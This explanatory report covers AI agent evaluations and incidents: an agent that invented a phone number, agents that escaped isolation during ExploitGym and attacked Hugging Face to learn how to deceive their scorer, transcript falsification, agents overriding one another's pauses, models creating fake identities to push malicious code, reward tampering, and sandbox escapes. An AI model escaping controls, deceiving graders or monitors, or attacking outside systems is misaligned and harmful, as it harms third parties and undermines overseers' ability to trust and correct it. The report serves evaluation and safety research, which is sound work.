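The experiment cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 building and submitting the app, and the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, it handed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes, unprompted, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, $975 would have paid for 28 hours of a ten-day wait. A test with a fixed budget could therefore have failed an agent for wasteful checking after it had finished all the difficult work.

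Reading the logs also revealed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval by a real institution is not a reliable measure of quality either.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because agents might soon submit spam apps in large numbers. A spammer would not need to check on each app around the clock, so the relevant cost is closer to $25 than to $1,000.

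### What a single run can establish

One success shows that a model can do a task, but not how reliably. Even a model that succeeds only 5% of the time could succeed on its single attempt, so one success cannot confidently rule out a rate that low. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that evaluators who can afford enough runs report success rates at a given cost.

They also admit that open-world evaluations cannot rank models well, because results may differ more between two runs of one model than between two models. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce a result on a live platform. The internet also changes, and a later agent might find a published account of how an earlier one did the task. Judging the work requires experts, who can miss things in records that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. When people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much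 it did by itself.

In the app experiment, Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the evaluators also didn't learn how the agent would have responded to a rejection. Although the test was live, it gave them little of the human feedback that simulations lack.

These limits matter less when the question is whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because one well-documented success can justify an alarm. But a single failure provides almost no reassurance, so open-world evaluations are poor at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators also can't test some threats, such as biological attacks, in a live setting, and they can run a live cyber attack only against a target whose owner has agreed to it.

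### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to make tests realistic. A model that notices signs of a test might behave well because of them or deliberately do badly, and either would make the result a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

Hiding those signs is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which it put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment does not show how often models look for such signs during a test or change their behaviour as a result.

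Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation. They reasoned that a capable model might work it out anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. This reasoning is convincing when the agent succeeds but not when it fails, because a model that knows about a test could fail on purpose.

Telling the agent may also have affected how it behaved. It knew that the evaluators would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the phone number. A test can thus give a sound answer about a model's ability and a misleading one about its tendencies. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show. (These tests measure whether a model respects the limits that people set for it.)

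### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in shared software infrastructure. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

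Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

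The attack began with agents that were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in the required way. They worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task, but expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. So they looked for a general method of deceiving the scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

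OpenAI emphasizes agents looking for solutions online more than METR does. The two explanations overlap, but METR's fits the evidence better, because OpenAI reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check these agents were trying to get past, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

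The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators need hard tasks to avoid saturation, but it can be hard to tell a very difficult task from an impossible one, and impossible tasks seem to encourage agents to look for another way to pass. Zero Energy, the range that AISI built without a planted route, carried the same risk. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears to be broken.

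The incident also came mainly from agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A large run budget may therefore give a model more opportunity to do something evaluators did not intend, even though they need one to measure its full ability.

METR's figures are approximate. Its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data. But METR reports that OpenAI removed no important evidence without saying so in the text, and OpenAI shared more transcripts when the researchers asked for them.

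### What tests of single agents miss

Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a way around a restriction by itself. An evaluator who tests ten agents separately has a 99% chance of seeing none succeed (0.999¹⁰). If 1,200 agents run at the same time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If the agents can also exchange messages, one success may let all of them get around the restriction.

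These odds are invented, but OpenAI describes the same mechanism. Agents that had reached the internet posted their methods on the message board, and other agents used those methods. Agents could also continue where another had stopped, so an attack could use more computing than the budget for one run allowed.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. A test that scores each agent separately would count such a run as a failure, even though the group had become more capable. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

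The agents also influenced one another's judgement. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. An evaluator who tested the first agent alone might have seen only the pause and been reassured.

A few agents can direct many others in this way. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found nine agents that received assignments originating with a single coordinator. The coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

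Other agents made the group less dangerous. Some refused to take part, and one rejected a proposal to politely email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Agents also ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. So an evaluator cannot estimate what a group will do by multiplying the results for one agent.

A better test would give the same tasks to agents with and without a way to communicate, inside a network with no outside connection. The difference in results would show how much communication adds. The test would need many agents, because a behaviour that begins with one agent in a thousand will probably not appear in a group of ten.

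### Live internet access at AISI

Later in July, AISI had a breach of its own. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all against real people and organisations.

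In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35. If both models were equally likely to act this way, Mythos 5 would have a lead at least this large about 2% of the time by chance. That calculation assumes independent runs, but one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the figures are a poor measure of how often either model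 would behave this way.

A mistake in the setup also contributed. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task within those limits and still exceeded them. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. However, AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for attacks.

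Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had turned off the filters and placed no limits on the network. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not why the other five models took no such action in 44 runs. Some of those models may have lacked the skill.

#### Other misconfigured tests

Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models reached real targets because of a mistake, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and found no others as serious.

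In August 2026, Axios reported that two independent testers, one of them AISI, had found more cases of models trying to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

Anthropic's incidents are good evidence of ability, since the models broke into real systems that nobody had prepared for a test. They are much weaker evidence of a tendency to break rules, because a model that takes its instructions at face value has reason to think that a real company's website is part of the simulation. AISI's case is harder to judge because AISI cannot yet say when the Mythos 5 agent recognised that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional.

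### Isolation and monitoring

AISI stopped all related tests and shut down the runs within an hour of the first alert. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer controls over what agents can reach. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

OpenAI took broader measures, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and delaying its largest planned training run. It also describes stronger barriers between its test environments, the internet and the rest of its infrastructure.

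Isolation makes a cyber test less realistic, because real attackers can download tools and look things up. Evaluators could compromise by allowing a few approved downloads, but these can also give agents a way out. In a similar setup at OpenAI, agents had no general internet access, only a shared service for installing software, and they used that service to escape. Even a narrow exception needs testing against the models that will use it. AISI had published a benchmark for this in March, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

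Fast enough monitoring would let evaluators keep more of the realism in their tests. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

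This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. The written record may also be incomplete. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models often did not mention this in their reasoning. In the July incident, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all of them were small.

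An alert also helps only if somebody understands it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, and resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs the company missed or failed to act on.

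In a later test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ordinary safeguards, namely the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The breach is therefore weak evidence of what these models would do for ordinary users, but stronger evidence of what might happen if someone stole a model or ran it inside a company without safeguards.

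Evaluators can measure ability without removing every safeguard. Filters that make a model refuse to write an attack would spoil a cyber test, but a monitor that stops the agent from touching anything outside the test network should have little effect on an honest score. Kapoor and colleagues had similar protection in their much safer experiment, since they checked on the agent daily and had to approve the app's public release. Even so, they found the false phone number only when they reviewed the logs.

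### Simulating the outside world

Evaluators can also simulate the outside world, including the people in it. AISI did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra to find out whether the model would attack software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the models' cyber filters.

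Astra behaved much as Mythos 5 had in July. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. This time the developers and projects were simulated, so AISI could let an attack run to the end and repeat it often enough to compare models, neither of which it could do safely on the live internet.

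AISI could also change one condition at a time. It changed the instructions to explicitly limit Astra to a list of local targets. The model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

The 29.2% is also difficult to interpret because Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A person might have refused Astra's requests, in which case the simulation overstates the danger of an agent under close supervision, though it may be quite accurate for an agent left running overnight.

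The result also seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings could be correct, because ordinary coding tasks may offer few reasons to attack anyone, whereas AISI's test was built around an attack. A more capable model can also complete attacks more often even if it is no more inclined to try. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because AISI also saw Astra engage in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the earlier models.

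#### What a simulation loses

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its test. Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which gives false reassurance, or it may treat the attack as part of a harmless exercise, which gives a false alarm. A more realistic simulation should reduce both errors, but the sandbox experiment in April suggests that a capable agent can find clues its evaluators overlooked.

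People are also hard to imitate. In July, a real maintainer became suspicious and rejected the malicious code. In a simulation, the rate of completed attacks depends on how trusting the evaluators make the simulated developers. The rate will be too high if the developers are too trusting, while a model may give up on attacks that would have worked on a busy volunteer if they are too suspicious.

Using a simulation is less of a drawback when a test measures only whether a model has the skill to attack a system. A model that breaks into a realistic simulated network has that skill, whether or not it thinks the network is real. The simulated network may still differ from the targets that matter. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy had no cloud service for managing users' identities, although most organisations rely on one. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model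 without internet access may fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download.

AISI could check a simulation by comparing it with a real incident. For example, it could place Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the July test and see whether the model again created fake identities and left accounts for later agents. If the model did, AISI would have more reason to trust the simulation's results for other models. The comparison would be rough, because the July actions came mostly from one line of activity and the model might have been exposed to reports of them by then.

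AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for designing such tests, but warns that evaluators also need to find failures that have not occurred before, and calls this an urgent open problem. A simulation contains only the people, services and weaknesses that its designers thought to include. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that the company's staff had provided for installing software.

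## Methods for deciding how severe a test should be

Designers seldom have the budget to test for every danger they can think of, so they have to divide it between tests that current models can nearly pass and tests of much more dangerous abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their theory takes the list of dangers as given, so evaluators also need ways to find scenarios that nobody has listed. Two candidates are reverse stress testing and "dark speculation".

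### The chance of noticing a dangerous model

Bova and colleagues rank all tests on a single scale of severity, where a higher number means a more dangerous ability. The best current model's true level on this scale, d, rises over time and cannot be observed. Evaluators estimate it as the level of the most severe test the model passes. The theory rules out false alarms, so this estimate is a lower bound on d.

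Tests also miss things. The sensitivity of the tests at a given severity, r, is roughly the number of passes to expect per point of the scale from a model that is capable of them. If r is 2, a capable model still has a 14% chance of passing nothing across a one-point stretch (e⁻²). Write R(x, z) for the total sensitivity between two levels x and z, which is r times the distance when r is constant. Then:

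P(estimate is no higher than y) = exp(−R(y, d))

The other quantities follow from this formula. If T is the capability threshold and m the top of the scale, then:

P(evaluators have noticed the crossing) = 1 − exp(−R(T, d))

P(they miss it altogether) = exp(−R(T, m))

The shortfall is the average distance between the estimate and the true level. If sensitivity, r, is constant, the shortfall soon settles at about 1/r. The lag is the time between a model crossing the threshold and a test revealing it, averaged over the crossings that evaluators notice. If models gain one point per time step, r is constant and the scale extends n points above the threshold, the lag is 1/r − n/(e^(rn) − 1) steps.

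In the paper's first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Cutting the sensitivity to a quarter triples the lag, from 0.5 to 1.5 steps, and raises the chance of missing the crossing to just under 10%. In a second example, evaluators have almost no tests above 6, much as METR ran short of long tasks. With the weaker tests, they miss the crossing 40% of the time. The lag falls to 1.27 steps because it excludes the crossings they miss, so reporting the lag alone would make the worse set of tests look better.

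### One budget spent three ways

Suppose current models are at 4, the threshold is 6, the scale ends at 10, and models gain a point every three months. Evaluators can run six units of testing, and each unit raises sensitivity by 1 across one point of the scale.

| Plan | Sensitivity | Shortfall when models reach the threshold | Noticed within 3 months of crossing | Noticed within 12 months | Average lag if noticed |
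|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | 2 from 4 to 7 | 0.5 points | 86% | 86% | 1.0 month |
| Most severe | 2 from 7 to 10 | 2.0 points | 0% | 99.8% | 4.5 months |
| Split evenly | 1 from 4 to 10 | 0.9 points | 63% | 98% | 2.8 months |

The first plan is the fastest, but if it doesn't detect a crossing in the first three months, it never will. It also depends on luck, because it would never detect the crossing if the threshold were at 7. The second plan almost always detects the crossing eventually, but evaluators see no sign of progress until models are well past the threshold. The even split avoids both problems.

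A fourth plan, which puts all six units between 6 and 7, is better than the other three for noticing the crossing. Evaluators who use it notice the crossing within three months 99.8% of the time, with an average lag of about two weeks. In this theory, tests below the threshold don't improve the chance of detecting a crossing.

Bova and colleagues still recommend a balance, for reasons the detection figures don't measure. Evaluators who see models approaching a threshold have time to prepare safeguards and better tests. The threshold may also be too high, in which case harm could occur before any model reaches it. These are good reasons, but they are judgments about how valuable a warning is. A developer that already had safeguards in place and trusted its threshold would have a fair case for the fourth plan.

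The stronger argument for balance applies when evaluators test repeatedly without knowing models' true capability level. Suppose that every three months they spend two units of their budget on the single point just above their latest estimate. The estimate then rises by 0.57 points on average while models gain 1, so after two years it is about 3.5 points too low. The gap keeps growing because evaluators aim each new test only slightly above a result that was already too low. Spreading the same two units over two points lets the estimate rise by up to 1.14 points on average, which is enough to stop the gap from growing indefinitely.

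Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar existing practice, in which developers choose a safety buffer, in training compute or in months, and a test result that indicates a model is still that far from the threshold. In the example, a developer with a three-month buffer would act once a model passes a test at 5. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also advises testing at the critical level and within a margin of it.

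### What the case for balance depends on

The lags in the table assume steady progress. If one release took models from 5.5 to 9, testers would notice the crossing 86% of the time with the near-frontier plan, 95% with the split and 98% with the most severe tests, so sudden jumps favour severe tests. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make surprises more likely, because developers who fund tests early and then cut spending would have accurate estimates at first and then lose track of the danger, possibly around the threshold.

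The theory also assumes that models do not evade the tests. If models deliberately failed nine in ten of the above-threshold tests they could pass, the split plan's sensitivity above the threshold would drop from 1 to 0.1, and the chance of detecting the crossing within a year would fall from 98% to 33%. More severe tests would then help little, and the money would be better spent on getting models to show what they can do.

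False alarms cause the opposite error, overestimating a model's ability. Because the estimate is the most severe test passed, one faulty test can raise it. Suppose evaluators run 100 tests that are beyond a model's ability, and the model has a 1% chance of passing each one by cheating or through a scoring mistake. They would overestimate the model 63% of the time. Adding severe tests makes an overestimate more likely, so an evaluator who follows the advice to balance should read the record of any surprising pass before acting on it.

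A single severity scale is also a simplification, because how two models rank can depend on which ability the scale measures, as it did for DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's cyber tests.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows r for any real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and could not work out a sensitivity from either. They accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and leave a fuller method to later work. Developers can therefore use the formulas to compare plans, but not to decide what share of their budget to put into severe tests.

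One of their suggestions would at least let evaluators check the current estimate. Before running new tests near the threshold, evaluators could write down what results to expect if the estimate is right and what to expect if it is too low. A surprising result would then be evidence about the older tests as well as the model.

### Starting from the failure

Reverse stress testing starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes, which can reveal scenarios that supervisors would otherwise overlook. Someone who started with depositors withdrawing money faster than Silicon Valley Bank could sell its bonds might well have identified rising interest rates, which the Fed's severe scenarios left out, as a possible cause. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a related automated search that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure in a simulator.

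Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that the method suits AI agents because analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios beforehand. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They simulate a company whose agents deal with customers and take up to 12 consequential actions per session. The failure they start from is a large, irreversible payment to an outsider.

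Reviewers in the simulation check the riskiest-looking actions and block 90% of the harmful ones they check, but they cannot keep up when many arrive at once. Even at its best, review lets an irreversible payment through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 660 times a year at a million sessions a year. A limit of one in a thousand sessions would allow 1,000 such payments a year.

The same reasoning can determine how many sessions a test needs. If the company could tolerate one irreversible payment every ten years, the failure rate would have to be below one in ten million sessions. Evaluators would need about 30 million test sessions without a failure to show that with 95% confidence. The simulation had 500,000 sessions and could not measure probabilities much below one in 100,000.

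Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the company should make the payment impossible for an agent, for example by sending all such payments through a separate system with its own authorisation. The evaluator then checks whether agents can get around the barrier, instead of measuring how often they make a bad payment. This test is more manageable but still demanding. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a service for installing software.

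A test that worsens several factors moderately can be more severe than one that pushes a single factor to an extreme. In the simulation, moderately worsening every factor at once, such as by making attacks more frequent and wider in reach, pushed losses to between 1.5 and 2.3 times the company's limits. Increasing only the correlation of attacks across sessions did not push losses over any of the single-session limits, although it would matter for many agents failing together.

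Nagaraj and Lee would judge a scenario's severity by how much it costs an attacker to bring about. The European Central Bank's measure rates a scenario as more severe the more it departs from past patterns. Cost seems the better guide for attacks, since an attacker can choose a method precisely because it is missing from the historical record.

#### Can anyone calibrate the numbers?

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their simulated company's parameters are all illustrative rather than measured. They call calibration the central unsolved problem, made harder because a competent attacker works to invalidate whatever frequencies a company has measured. They argue that their main conclusion, that no amount of detection or repair can substitute for prevention against irreversible harm, is a theorem and does not depend on the numbers.

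This reply is only partly convincing, because the theorem assumes that reviewers cannot stop the irreversible action. In the worked example, the company's limit for the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is $2,500, but that average is about $148,000 even if the company eliminates every other kind of loss. If reviewers could stop 90% of the irreversible payments, the average would fall to about $14,800. They would need to stop more than 98% to bring it within the limit, so the share they can stop still matters. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the theorem weakens if reviewers can stop some of these actions, and that a company has to defend the assumption for each system.

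A better defence of the method is that some decisions would be the same even if the estimate were badly wrong. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the company would still make 66 irreversible payments a year, which few companies would accept. An evaluator can ask how wrong an invented number would have to be to change the decision. If it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more, as is probably the case here, a rough number is enough.

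### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Reverse stress testing requires somebody to name the failure, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with failures that nobody has imagined. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who rely on experience consider only the first group, a habit the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

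Their proposed remedy is modelled on terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The insurers had no such event in their records, but they knew which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this routinely for AI. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the process repeats. Each round should move some events from the third group into the second.

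A simple version of their mathematics treats total losses up to time t as a sum:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events by time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

Suppose AI agents have caused two break-ins a year, each costing $10 million. The expected loss based on these past events is $20 million a year. A scenario team then describes an agent that corrupts a widely used software update, and the underwriters expect this to happen once in 200 years and cost $20 billion. That adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, so the imagined event accounts for five sixths of the total.

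The objection about calibration is even more serious here, because nobody can check a once-in-200-years estimate by waiting. If the underwriters' frequency estimate were off by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anywhere from $30 million to about $1 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that their process cannot remove this deep uncertainty, but they argue that, under reasonable assumptions, it gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. An analyst who counts only past events is in effect assigning zero probability to everything else. They add that the process can restrain alarm as well as complacency, because an underwriter has to assess each frightening scenario and may give it a very low probability.

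This reply is right that zero is a poor estimate, but a bad guess can be worse. If the corrupted update were a once-in-10,000-years event, it would add only $2 million a year. The true total would then be $22 million, much closer to the $20 million estimated from past events alone than to $120 million. So whether the process helps depends on how good the underwriters are.

Two features of the design should make them better. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, which makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a story are likely to find it believable. They also want the stories to include many causes and possible countermeasures. This detail can mislead, since a vivid story feels more likely even though each added condition makes it less likely. But it also lets an underwriter estimate the probability of each step. If a scenario requires six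 steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶).

Breaking a story into steps also lets evaluators test some of the steps and compare the results with the underwriters' forecasts. Such forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, while AISI underestimated the models that attacked Zero Energy. Scoring many forecasts would show which underwriters tend to be right about the steps that can be tested, but it would reveal much less about how well they judge the last step, the catastrophe itself.

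## How long evaluators get, and what the rules require

Good scenarios and tests take months to prepare. AISI, for example, spent five months building Zero Energy. But outside evaluators often receive a new model only a week or two before its release.

The time testers get became a public issue in April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but was giving testers only days with its new model, o3. The report drew on eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Some of GPT-4's concerning abilities were discovered only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should have been getting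 more cautious, not less.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument is convincing for question sets and coding tasks, which a computer can run and score overnight, but less so for the specialised tests OpenAI had earlier committed to. In those tests, OpenAI would fine-tune a model (train it further) to find out how much the model could help with, for example, a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this fine-tuning only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

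The report also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of finished models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may have been true of o3, but it can't be assumed for other models. When AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, only the newer one completed the simulated attack on an industrial control system.

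### METR's test of o3

METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the period as three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

In that time, METR estimated o3's 50% time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than it had expected from past trends. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but it might not have been able to tell from the outputs it had.

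METR has had less time with some other models.

| Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI and others | Six months | The Decoder |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Outside evaluators | About one week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Ten business days | METR |

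Short access can leave evaluators without a conclusion. After testing o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, METR reported that neither model had outperformed the best public model, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities. Small changes to the software around the models had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and evaluators suspect that faults in the setup caused 30 of its 60 failures, its real score could be as high as 70. The evaluators would need more time to find out.

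### What takes calendar time

With more computers, evaluators can run a hundred attempts in parallel, but to improve elicitation they still have to study what went wrong, change the prompt or tools, and try again. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If evaluators then need a day to read the records and adjust the setup, each round takes about 67 hours, so they can finish two rounds in one week or ten in four weeks.

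Evaluators also need time to read the records of a model's attempts. If the model cheats in 1% of attempts, they must read about 300 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes per record. Several people could share the work, but an outside group may have only a few who know the tests well enough to do it.

Tests with human participants take the longest, and a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would not fit even in a four-week window.

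Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually have no time to design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed tests. More time can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators can rerun a test that gave a surprising result.

### Deeper access as a partial substitute

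Better access to a model can save some of this time. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them fully inspect and change those workings.

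One form of grey-box access shows the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. Evaluators with black-box access would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Evaluators with this grey-box access can calculate the answer's probability from the token probabilities, if they know what the answer is. This works for a short answer but not for a 32-step cyber attack, which can succeed in too many ways to list in advance.

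Information from the developer also helps. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer accurately.

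Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator could work out a model's size from its token probabilities, misuse a version without safeguards, or take knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as having evaluators work on the developer's premises and use accounts that expire automatically. Access and time also depend on each other, since permission to fine-tune a model is of little use if the evaluator's access ends before the training is finished.

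Even an evaluator with good access may not be free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

### The EU's Code of Practice

According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI treats a testing window of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that time to test Opus 5.5.

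Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, notes in its guide to the AI Act that the Code is voluntary. A developer can sign it as a way of complying with the Act's legal obligations.

#### Outside evaluators

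According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model. The developer is exempt if it has already shown the model to be as safe as another model, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The first exception spares evaluators from retesting every small update. The second could weaken the rule considerably, because few groups can do this work. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic announced at least four models: Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A single team that spent 20 business days on each would have needed 16 weeks to test one developer's models.

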